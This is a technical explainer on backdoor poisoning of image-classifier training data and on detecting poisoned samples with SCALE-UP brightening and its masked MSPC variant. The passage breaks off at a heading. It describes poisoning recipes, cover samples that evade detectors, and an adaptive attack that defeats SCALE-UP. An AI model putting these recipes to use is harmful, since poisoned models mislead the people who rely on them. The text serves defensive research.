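# SCALE-UP and contrastive scoring: finding poisoned training samples, and why clean samples are flagged

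## Backdoors in training data and how a detector is judged

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by the attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker may only need to alter some of the training samples and wait for somebody else to train on them, without touching the model itself. This is a worry for anyone who takes data from the web or an outside supplier. Several kinds of detector try to find the altered samples. One family compares a model's responses to the same sample under two conditions. Its best-known member, SCALE-UP, brightens an image and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

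### How a few samples plant a backdoor

Suppose the victim plans to train on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker picks 75 pictures of trucks, cats and so on, stamps a small black-and-white patch in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird", the target class. Training adjusts the model to match the labels, and in a picture of a truck, only the patch supports the label "bird", so the model comes to rely on the patch. The attacker can then add the same patch to almost any picture to make the model label it "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019) ran this attack and found that about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, made it very effective.

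The recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, and the attack is named after the paper. In their experiments on handwritten digits with a single-pixel trigger, the backdoored models' error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A validation set contains no triggers, so the usual accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, used the BadNets attack to poison 150 CIFAR-10 images. The resulting model assigned 99.9% of triggered test images to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained without poison.

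Size alone does not protect a dataset from poisoning. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 face images, fewer than one in ten thousand, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The paper also introduced the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the picture instead of stamping a patch on it.

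### Labels, hidden triggers and cover samples

Anyone who looks at a truck labeled "bird" can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that a defender can exploit such visible mislabeling with little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 worst fits.

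In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right to a human. Stamping the patch on pictures of birds does not work well, because the model can recognise a bird by its own features without learning the patch. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. Their Label-Consistent attack first makes the images harder to recognise, for instance with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier. The patch then becomes easier to learn than the image's own features. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success for half of the classes.

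Other attacks use wrong labels but make the trigger hard to see. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) applies the same slight, smooth warp to the whole of each image. In its inspection test, people misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces ISSBA, which some papers call SSBA. ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a short text string in each image as faint noise. The trigger differs from one image to the next, so a defender cannot search for a repeated pattern.

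Some attackers also add cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger, or something close to it, but keep their correct label. If every triggered image had the target label, the model could learn to predict that label from the trigger alone. Cover samples make that rule fail on part of the training set, so the model has to use the rest of the image too, and the poisoned samples are less distinct in its internal representations. Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues, uses 150 relabelled images and 150 cover samples. It also weakens the trigger during training by blending in only half of the pattern's sixteen pieces, then uses the full pattern at test time. The attack's success rate falls to 76.5%, but it is much harder to detect. SPECTRE, a detector that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations, caught 96.4% of the poisoned samples under the ordinary Blended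 attack and 6.9% under Adaptive-Blend.

WaNet also uses cover samples. Nguyen and Tran apply randomly altered warps to some images but keep the correct labels, which teaches the model to respond to one specific warp. They relabel 10% of the images and use another 20% as cover samples, so a poisoning rate that counts only relabelled images greatly understates how much of the data the attacker has altered. Qi and colleagues leave cover samples out of their detection rate, while Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, report a separate "cover rate". Readers comparing detection figures across papers need to check which convention each paper uses.

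### Two jobs for a detector

Papers on detection often fail to distinguish between two tasks. In the first, a model is already in use, perhaps behind another company's interface, and the detector screens each input as it arrives. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for this task, as a "firewall" around a model that the defender can only query. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also addresses this task, with a method that finds triggers in inputs and removes them without access to the training data. In the second task, the defender has a dataset of doubtful origin and wants to remove the poisoned samples before training the final model on the rest.

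Finding poisoned samples in a training set is easy to confuse with detecting triggered inputs at the inference stage, when the model is in use, because the same score can serve both. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) puts both in a single category, "data-level defenses". *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, separates them and lists SCALE-UP as an inference-stage defence. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied SCALE-UP's score to training sets.

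A filter that rejects a clean input denies one user an answer, whereas a cleaning step that rejects clean samples deprives the final model of information, which makes it worse for everyone who uses it later.

A defender who cleans a training set has more information and control. Yang and colleagues assume this defender has the full dataset, including labels, and complete control of training. Pal and colleagues add that the defender may train any model to inspect the data. Usually the defender trains a throwaway model on the suspect data without cleaning it first. If the data contain a backdoor, the model learns it, and the detector looks for its traces.

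The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or even whether any samples are poisoned. *SAGE* (2026) and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assume much the same. The works differ in how much trusted data they require. Pal and colleagues use none, and neither does the method in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Yang and colleagues assume a small clean reference set, by default 30 images per class. *SAGE* assumes a few verified examples of both clean and poisoned samples, which is a strong assumption for a defender who does not know whether an attack took place.

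A routine cleaning step will often run on data that nobody has poisoned, where every flagged sample is a clean one lost from training. Qi and colleagues tried four detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Two removed nothing, SPECTRE removed 1.5% of the images, and Spectral Signatures, an older detector that also looks for outlying representations, removed 15%.

### Counting hits and losses

Pal and colleagues illustrate the cleaning problem with a set of 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned samples. Suppose a detector sorts such a set as follows (the counts are invented):

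| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Clean | 11,250 | 33,750 | 45,000 |
| Total | 16,000 | 34,000 | 50,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 4,750 of 5,000, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 11,250 of 45,000, or 25%. Qi and colleagues call these the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 4,750 of 16,000, or about 30%. It falls further when poisoned samples are rarer.

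All three figures depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each sample a score, and someone has to choose how suspicious a sample must be before it is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

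An AUROC of 0.95 sounds close to perfect, yet it is entirely compatible with the table above. Assume that the clean scores and the poisoned scores each follow a normal curve of the same width, and that the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to *d* ≈ 2.32. To catch 95% of the poisoned samples, the defender must put the threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the poisoned average. That is only about 0.68 above the clean average, and a quarter of all clean samples score higher than that. The defender loses some 11,250 clean images. With an AUROC of 0.99 the same calculation still gives an FPR of 5%, or 2,250 images.

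Real scores need not follow normal curves, and other distributions can make cleaning discard even more clean samples. If 5% of the clean samples outscore every poisoned one and the other 95% score below them all, the AUROC is again 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one poisoned sample also discards at least 2,250 clean ones. AUROC averages over all pairs of poisoned and clean samples, whereas the number of clean samples lost depends on those with the most suspicious scores. Guo and colleagues give their main comparison in AUROC, which is suitable for ranking methods. Someone about to delete data needs the TPR and FPR at a stated threshold, which Yang and colleagues report.

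A high TPR is not safety either. The detector in the table misses 250 poisoned images, more than three times the number that sufficed for Turner and colleagues on a dataset of the same size. Whether the survivors still plant a backdoor is a question about the model that trains on them, and the measure for it is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Turner and colleagues,

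ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*<sub>target</sub> | *y* ≠ *y*<sub>target</sub> ],

where *f* is the trained model, *T* adds the trigger to a test image *x*, and *y* is the image's true label. The condition on the right leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since a correct answer on those would pass for a successful attack. Wu and colleagues pair ASR with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. A cleaning step should bring the first down and leave the second alone.

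### Contrastive scoring

SPECTRE and related methods examine a sample's internal representation in one model, under one condition, and look for a separate cluster or an outlier. Adaptive-Blend shows how an attacker can make poisoned samples harder to distinguish this way. Contrastive scoring instead compares one model's responses to a sample under two conditions, or the responses of two models, and computes a score from how far they agree. The reasoning is that predictions depend mainly on the trigger for poisoned samples and on the pictured object for clean ones, so a change that disturbs one kind of evidence more than the other should separate the two groups.

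The defender can vary the input, the model's weights, or the training data. STRIP, which predates SCALE-UP, varies the input. As Li and colleagues describe it, STRIP superimposes other images on the suspect one and treats unusually steady predictions as a sign of a trigger. SCALE-UP also varies the input, but does so by multiplying the pixel values. PSBD in effect varies the weights by applying dropout, which switches off random units of the network, and measures how far the prediction shifts. Confusion Training varies the data by mixing in clean samples with deliberately wrong labels, so that the model struggles to fit clean images but still fits the poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues class Confusion Training with methods that vary the model, which is fair because different training data produce a different model. Multiplying pixel values or applying dropout requires only extra predictions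 from a model that the defender has already trained, whereas changing the data requires more training.

Contrastive scoring is different from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching items similar representations and unrelated items dissimilar ones. Contrastive scoring sets no training objective, and a defender can apply it to an ordinary classifier. It may or may not suit a model trained with contrastive learning.

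Clean samples do not necessarily respond alike. If a clean image's prediction stays the same after the change, the detector cannot distinguish it from a poisoned one. On a BadNets-poisoned set, Pal and colleagues found that the SCALE-UP score was lower on average for clean images than for poisoned ones, but varied widely within both groups.

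## Scoring an image by brightening it: the SCALE-UP procedure

To compute a SCALE-UP score, the defender needs only the image and a trained classifier. The method of Guo and colleagues uses only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities. For each image, the defender does the following:

1. Get the model's label for the unaltered image.
2. Make five brighter copies by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.
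3. Clip the copies to the allowed range. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so anything above 1 becomes 1.
4. Get the model's label for each copy.
5. Compute the share of copies that keep the original label. This is the scaled prediction consistency, or SPC.
6. Flag the image if its SPC exceeds a chosen threshold *T*.

As a formula,

SPC(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*n*∈*S*</sub> **1**[ *C*(*n*·*x*) = *C*(*x*) ],

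where *C*(*x*) is the label the model gives to image *x*, *S* is the set of multipliers {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}, |*S*| is their number, and *n*·*x* is the clipped copy. The bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The label stored in the dataset plays no part, since the comparison is with the model's own prediction.

The first multiplier, ×3, raises any pixel value above one third to the maximum, and the last, ×11, does the same to any value above one eleventh. Clipping acts on red, green and blue separately, so colours also shift. For example, a dark brown of (0.4, 0.2, 0.05) becomes orange at ×3 and yellow at ×5. An ordinary daylight photograph ends up mostly white, with a few dark shapes left.

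Here are three invented images, scored by a model with a backdoor whose target class is "bird":

| Image | Unaltered | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Clean truck in daylight | truck | truck | truck | ship | airplane | airplane | 0.4 |
| Poisoned truck with the trigger patch | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | 1.0 |
| Clean black cat at dusk | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 1.0 |

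The clean truck loses its detail and, from ×7 on, its label. The patch holds the poisoned truck at "bird" throughout. Most of the cat's pixels start below one eleventh, so they never reach the ceiling, and brightening works like a longer exposure. The cat gets exactly the same score as the poisoned truck, and no threshold on SPC can separate them. (Darkness is only one of several reasons why a clean image may pass.)

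Such ties are common because five multipliers allow only six scores: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lowering *T* from 0.95 to 0.85 flags no more images, but lowering it to 0.75 adds every image that scores 0.8. Suppose 4,500 of 45,000 clean images score 1.0 and another 3,600 score 0.8. The defender then loses 4,500 clean images at *T* = 0.85 and 8,100 at *T* = 0.75. No threshold gives a loss between those two numbers, and any threshold that flags images loses at least 4,500 clean ones.

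Ties also affect how to read an AUROC. If every poisoned image scores 1.0, and so does a share *q* of the clean ones, then each tied pair counts half and

AUROC = 1 − *q*/2.

An AUROC of 0.95 then means that a tenth of the clean images are indistinguishable from poison.

More multipliers would give finer steps. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Guo and colleagues found that detection improved as they added multipliers and was best in most settings with eleven or more. But the extra copies are partly redundant. The ×9 and ×11 copies, for example, differ only where a pixel value started below one ninth, so for a bright photograph they are nearly identical and will usually get the same label.

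Guo and colleagues found that the extra predictions made the model about 5% slower than prediction without any defence. One reviewer doubted this, given how many copies the model has to classify. Guo and colleagues explained in their *Rebuttal* that they send all the copies to the model as one batch, which the hardware processes in parallel. For cleaning a training set, the total computation matters more than the delay, but it is still small compared with training. The method makes 300,000 predictions for 50,000 images, whereas training for 200 passes through the data, as Guo and colleagues did, means processing 10 million images.

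### Why a backdoor should survive brightening

Earlier work on backdoors in physical scenes had suggested that raising a trigger's pixel values does not weaken the attack and may strengthen it. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is cannot brighten it alone, so Guo and colleagues multiplied every pixel value in the image and tracked the model's confidence in the label it gave the original image. They tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, BadNets (with a 4×4 patch of random pixel values) and ISSBA. In the backdoored models, confidence fell for clean images as the multiplier grew but stayed fairly steady for poisoned ones. In a model trained without poison, confidence fell for both kinds of image.

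The unpoisoned model did not keep its labels for triggered pictures as they were brightened, so the steadiness must come from what the backdoored model has learned, not from triggered pictures being easier to classify when bright. If a defender's model fails to learn the backdoor, there is no steadiness to detect.

Guo and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that a network responds more linearly to a trigger than to ordinary features. If the evidence for "bird" grows in proportion to the patch's pixel values, multiplying those values adds to it. But clipping destroys much of the edges, shading and colour that the network uses to recognise a truck. A pure black and white patch is exactly the same in all five copies, because black pixels stay at zero when multiplied and white pixels are clipped back to white.

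This intuition suits a patch better than ISSBA's faint noise or WaNet's slight warp, which clipping should erase in bright areas. SCALE-UP nevertheless detected both attacks well in the original tests. To test whether any disturbance would work, Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening with random noise of increasing strength. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.928 to 0.724, and the noise version did no better than guessing on WaNet (0.497) and ISSBA (0.421). The researchers suspect that features tied to an invisible, image-wide trigger are less robust to noise, but they have no theory that explains the difference.

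### The theorem and its condition

Guo and colleagues do prove a result about brightening, for a simpler model than a neural network. Kernel regression predicts by a weighted vote of the training samples, in which near samples count for much and distant ones for almost nothing. The weight of training sample *x<sub>i</sub>* in the vote on an image *x* is

*K*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) = exp(−2γ‖*x* − *x<sub>i</sub>*‖²), with γ > 0,

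and the model's score for the target class is

φ<sub>t</sub>(*x*) = (weight of clean target-class samples + weight of poisoned samples) / (weight of all samples).

Let *N<sub>b</sub>* be the number of clean samples and *N<sub>p</sub>* the number of poisoned ones. The theorem states that as *N<sub>p</sub>* approaches *N<sub>b</sub>*, the model assigns a triggered image to the target class at every multiplier *n* ≥ 1.

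The target class wins if the poisoned samples together outweigh the clean ones, because φ<sub>t</sub> is then at least one half. With equal numbers, the proof can pair each poisoned sample with the clean image underneath it. Outside the trigger the two are identical, so any difference in their distance from the brightened image comes from the trigger area. At a pixel where the trigger has the value *t* and the clean image has *x<sub>i</sub>*, the clean image's squared distance minus the poisoned sample's is

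(*nt* − *x<sub>i</sub>*)² − (*nt* − *t*)² = δ² + 2(*n* − 1)δ*t*, where δ = *t* − *x<sub>i</sub>*.

A positive result means the poisoned sample is nearer and has more weight. The term δ² is never negative, and SCALE-UP assumes the other term averages about zero.

That assumption is harmless for black and white triggers, where the second term cannot be negative, but it is less safe for a dark grey one. For example, if a trigger pixel of 0.3 covers a bright spot of 0.8, the trigger pixel becomes 0.9 at ×3. This is much closer to the clean image than to the original trigger, and the expression comes to −0.35.

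The condition that poisoned and clean samples be equal in number is a bigger problem, because it means a poisoning rate of 50%. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% of the data in their experiments, which leaves between nine and nineteen clean samples for each poisoned one. The BadNets attack by Qi and colleagues, with 150 poisoned images in 50,000, leaves about 332. The proof also assumes that brightened pixel values can grow without limit, but the actual procedure clips them.

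Guo and colleagues take the theorem to also cover a network that overfits its poisoned samples. That is a plausible guess, but the proof does not establish it. The theorem also gives no reason why the network's label for a clean image should change when the image is brightened, so it sets no limit on false positives.

### Correcting for differences between classes

Clean images of some classes keep their labels under brightening more often than those of other classes. With a single threshold for the whole dataset, these classes account for a disproportionate share of false positives. Guo and colleagues therefore propose a variant that uses trusted clean images to measure what is normal for each class. They assume 100 images per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, detection improved with more trusted images and levelled off at about 100 per class.

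For each class, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of SPC over the trusted images. The defender then compares a suspect image with the figures for its predicted class. The usual way to do this is a z-score, (SPC(*x*) − μ)/σ, which measures how many standard deviations the image lies above the class average. The formula printed in the paper is different:

NSPC(*x*) = SPC(*x*) − μ/σ.

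Here σ divides only the mean. The formula may be missing a pair of brackets, and the definition of σ also appears to contain a mistake, since it subtracts the mean from the image *x* instead of from its SPC. But Guo and colleagues say they "automatically balance" the two terms to bring them to the same level. A z-score would not need that step, so they may have meant the formula as printed. They do not give the balancing rule.

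The two formulas can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose clean images have a mean SPC of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 in class A, and a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05 in class B. An image with an SPC of 0.8 has a z-score of 0.67 in class A and 12 in class B, so it is far more suspicious in class B. The printed formula, before any balancing, gives −1.2 in class A and −3.2 in class B, which makes the same image less suspicious in class B. In the instructions published with their code, Guo and colleagues explain how to extract SPC values and rerun the WaNet test but do not mention normalisation. Anyone who reimplements the variant should state which formula they used.

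Both formulas use only SPC and the predicted label, so they can't separate a clean bird from a poisoned "bird" if each scores 1.0. Normalisation changes only how images of different classes rank against each other, and sometimes it makes the ranking worse. Successfully poisoned images are all predicted as the target class, in this case bird. If clean birds usually keep their predicted label when brightened and clean cats do not, a z-score lowers every poisoned "bird" relative to the harmless black cat.

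### The original tests

Guo and colleagues tested six attacks: BadNets, Label-Consistent, WaNet, ISSBA, PhysicalBA and TUAP. PhysicalBA is a patch attack designed for physical scenes, where the trigger's position and appearance can vary. TUAP is a clean-label attack whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation spread over the whole image. The AUROCs below are for ResNet models, and "normalised" means the variant that uses 100 clean images per class.

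| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | Normalised, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet | Normalised, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
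| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

STRIP does slightly better on BadNets but fails completely on WaNet and ISSBA, and these two attacks account for most of SCALE-UP's lead. Normalisation adds only 0.005 on one dataset and 0.004 on the other. Even that gain may not be due to normalisation alone, because according to their appendix, Guo and colleagues trained the models for the tests with clean data differently, planting additional backdoors aimed at other labels.

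The choice of network matters more. With VGG-19, an older design, the averages on Tiny ImageNet were 0.868 without clean data and 0.887 with it. For ISSBA, the result without clean data fell from 0.948 to 0.767.

If every poisoned image scored 1.0, the AUROC of 0.971 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 would imply that 5.8% of clean images also scored 1.0, or about 2,600 out of 45,000. A reviewer objected that losing even about 2% of camera frames to false alarms would be unacceptable for a self-driving car. SCALE-UP accepts in its *Rebuttal* that catching all the poison may mean flagging some clean samples, and leaves the user to set the threshold *T* accordingly.

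The main tests also used strong backdoors, with an attack success rate of at least 98%. Guo and colleagues expect detection to degrade sharply when the success rate is low. They tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates down to 0.4%, where the model assigned fewer than 70% of triggered images to the target class. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the triggered images that were assigned to that class, and above 0.8 for all triggered images. They also report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They suspect that models overfit the clean images in these datasets too, which makes clean predictions as stable under brightening as poisoned ones.

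An attacker who knows about the score can defeat it. When Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that its trigger would stop working on brightened images, the AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. They argue that the resulting backdoor is fragile, because a little random noise greatly reduces its success rate but barely affects an ordinary BadNets backdoor. This helps someone who runs a suspect model and can add noise to each input, but not someone deciding which samples to delete from a suspect dataset. The attacker in this test controlled the training objective, though, which someone who only supplies data does not.

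### Scoring the images a model trained on

All these tests used images from outside the training set. Guo and colleagues took the standard test images, with and without triggers, and added slightly noisy copies of both. Their ethics statement limits the method to filtering test samples. In the *Rebuttal*, they say that a defender with access to the training data could also use the method to filter poisoned training samples, but they report no experiment testing this. Pal and colleagues, among others, later tried it.

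The formula is the same for a training set, but the model has already been trained on these images. By the end of training, a network usually gives nearly every training image the label it came with. A clean test image may lie close to the boundary between two classes, so that the model's prediction changes at the first multiplier. Training has pushed the model towards confident, correct answers on clean training images, so more of their brightened copies may keep the label. Clean scores would then rise, and the defender would lose more clean images at any given threshold. Guo and colleagues suspect the same problem on digits and traffic signs. Its severity depends on whether the close fit carries over to brightened copies, which the model did not train on.

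Many engineers randomly vary the brightness of images during training to make a model more robust. This also trains the model to keep the same label when a clean image is brightened. Guo and colleagues used data augmentation only for the PhysicalBA attack. A defender who trains a model only to inspect the data can also leave it out.

Poisoned samples also behave differently in a training set than at test time. If a weak backdoor fails to make the model classify a triggered truck as "bird" at test time, the attack has failed, and missing the image does little harm. If the same truck is in the training set with the label "bird", the model may have memorised the image without relying on the trigger. It may then stop predicting "bird" when the image is brightened, so the sample gets a low score and stays in the data. A defender cleaning a dataset has to find poisoned samples whether or not they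 would work as attacks, so the AUROC above 0.95 for successful attacks is weak evidence of performance on this task. Training sets may also contain cover samples, which had no counterpart in the test-time evaluation.

The class-normalised variant can also make clean training images look suspicious if the trusted images were left out of training. The baseline SPC values then come from images the model has not fitted, so if fitting raises the scores of clean training images, they will stand out against that baseline. Adding the trusted images to the training set makes the comparison fairer.

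A defender can also restore test-time conditions for the whole dataset by splitting it in half, training a model on each half, and scoring each image with the model that did not train on it. This takes two training runs, and each model trains on only about half of the poisoned samples. If the full set has 150 poisoned images, that is about 75 per model, and the backdoor may then be too weak for brightening to reveal.

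## Why clean images pass the brightness test and poisoned ones fail it

An image keeps its label under brightening either because clipping spares the part of the picture that the model relies on, or because clipping removes so much that the model outputs a default label that happens to match the original. SCALE-UP separates poisoned images from clean ones only if clipping preserves triggers but not ordinary objects.

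### Clean images that keep their label

Here are three grey levels that could occur in one photograph, with their values after brightening and clipping:

| | Unaltered | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dark object | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Grey object | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grey object merges with the background at ×3, but the dark one keeps its outline throughout. Pal and colleagues found that when clean images scored high, it was usually because they contained dark objects of this kind.

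*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that brightening leaves pure black and white pixels unchanged, so clean images with many such pixels keep their predictions. If an image has only pure black and white pixels, all its brightened copies are identical and it scores exactly 1.0, whatever the model has learned. This may help explain why SCALE-UP struggles with handwritten digits, which are mostly white strokes on black, though Guo and colleagues attributed the problem to overfitting.

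Less often, a bright image turns completely white. All completely white images are the same input, so the model gives them all the same label. Only images that already had that label keep it, so false positives of this kind all fall in one class. Pal and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 airplane that is still classified as an airplane after it has vanished into white at ×5, ×7, ×9 and ×11.

Sometimes a meaningless remnant is enough to keep the model's prediction unchanged as an image is brightened. Pal and colleagues found a cat picture in which brightening erased the cat but left a yellow patch, and the model kept predicting "cat" up to ×9 brightness. They pasted the patch onto a black image and onto faint random noise, and the model labelled both "cat". The patch had no such effect on another photograph, so its association with the label was weak and mattered only once brightening had removed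 everything else.

An uneven dataset can also give the model a default label. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank every digit class in MNIST except the attacker's target class. SCALE-UP flagged 17.5% of clean images when the target class was twice the size of each of the others, 56.8% when it was ten times the size, and 84.3% when it was a hundred times the size. They attribute the rise to the model's bias towards the majority class, which makes its predictions on clean images steadier too. At 200 to 1, however, the detector flagged almost no images, poisoned or clean.

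### Poisoned images that lose their label

A white patch on a light grey wall with pixel value 0.4 is invisible at ×3, because the wall turns white too. A coloured patch can lose its pattern even on a dark background. For example, a pixel of (0.9, 0.5, 0.35) becomes pure white at ×3. In one of Pal and colleagues' ImageNet examples, the model assigns an image with a BadNets patch to the target, class 1, but assigns its brightened copies from ×5 onwards to class 71.

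The Blended attack is more exposed, because its trigger is faint and covers the whole picture. Pal and colleagues built each poisoned image as

*x*′ = 0.8*x* + 0.2*t*,

where *x* is the original pixel and *t* the trigger pixel, both between 0 and 1. The trigger adds at most 0.2. Brightening erases it completely wherever 0.8*x* alone reaches the ceiling, which happens when

*x* ≥ 1.25/*n*.

Multiplying the brightness by 3 erases the trigger from every pixel above 0.42. At ×7 the threshold falls to 0.18, and at ×11 to 0.11. But on a black pixel, ×5 stretches the trigger over the full range from 0 to 1 and makes it far stronger. The same trigger can therefore survive in a night scene and disappear from a beach photograph.

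Pal and colleagues report that the Blended trigger practically vanishes at ×7 on CIFAR-10, and in their re-test plain SPC could not tell Blended images from clean ones. (The CIFAR-10 image they chose to illustrate this is a poor example, since the labels printed under it stay at the target class throughout. Their ImageNet example does switch, from class 1 to class 159.)

Smaller multipliers would preserve more triggers, but they would also preserve more of the clean objects that brightening is supposed to destroy. The defender therefore needs a way to protect only the trigger, without knowing where it is.

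### A mask that should isolate the trigger

Pal and colleagues' repair is mask-aware SPC, or MSPC. It learns a single mask *m*, shared by all images, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Before brightening an image, the defender subtracts a small constant τ from every pixel and multiplies the result by the mask, position by position:

*x<sup>m</sup>* = (*x* − τ) ⊙ *m*, with τ = 0.1.

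Ideally the mask is close to zero everywhere except on the trigger. It then removes the dark cat before the brightening starts, so the cat's outline can no longer keep the predicted label from changing.

The shift delays clipping for faint patterns. Two neighbouring pixels of 0.12 and 0.20 both clip to white at ×9. The shift lowers them to 0.02 and 0.10, which become 0.18 and 0.90 at ×9, so they still contrast. A white pixel falls only to 0.90 and clips again at ×2, but the mask can help there. A mask value of 0.05 turns 0.90 into 0.045, which reaches only 0.54 at ×12. Pal and colleagues drew their masks with visibility cut-offs between 0.001 and 0.08, which suggests that useful mask values can be very small.

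The score also changes. MSPC uses the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12, and each masked copy counts +1 if the model gives it the label of the original, unmasked image and −1 if it does not:

MSPC(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*n*∈*S*</sub> φ<sub>*n*</sub>, where φ<sub>*n*</sub> = +1 if *C*(*n*·*x<sup>m</sup>*) = *C*(*x*), and −1 otherwise.

To find the trigger the defender needs to know which images are poisoned, and to find the poisoned images the defender needs to know the trigger. Pal and colleagues treat this as a bi-level optimisation, in which one problem contains another. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if image *i* is a suspect and 0 if it is not. The upper level chooses the suspects:

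minimise over *w*: Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *w<sub>i</sub>*) · MSPC(*x<sub>i</sub>*).

In words, the images left over as clean should have the lowest possible total score. The lower level fits the mask to the current suspects:

minimise over *m*: (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* · (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*n*∈*S*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *F*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ‖ *F*(*n*·*x<sub>i</sub><sup>m</sup>*) ) + λ‖*m*‖<sub>1</sub>.

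Here *N* is the number of images, and *F*(*x*) is the model's full list of class probabilities. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The mask should therefore change the model's output on the suspects as little as possible. The last term is λ times the sum of the mask values, which penalizes masks that keep more of the image than necessary. The lower level uses probabilities because a label either matches or doesn't, and gradient descent cannot optimize a quantity that changes only in jumps.

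The procedure alternates between the two levels:

1. Set the mask to 1 everywhere.
2. Hold the mask fixed, score all the images and mark those with a positive score as suspects.
3. Hold the suspects fixed and improve the mask by gradient descent.
4. Return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues ran four rounds with ten passes of mask fitting in each. Step 2 doesn't account for how the mask depends on the set of suspects, so the alternation isn't guaranteed to find the best pair. Pal and colleagues call the method a compromise that worked well enough.

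If the first round resembles plain SPC with the same cut-off, it flags about 635 poisoned images and 8,200 clean ones under the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. The mask can probably still find the trigger, because the poisoned images share one pattern while the clean ones show different objects in different places. This reasoning does not extend to ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image and which Pal and colleagues did not test.

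### Why zero is the threshold

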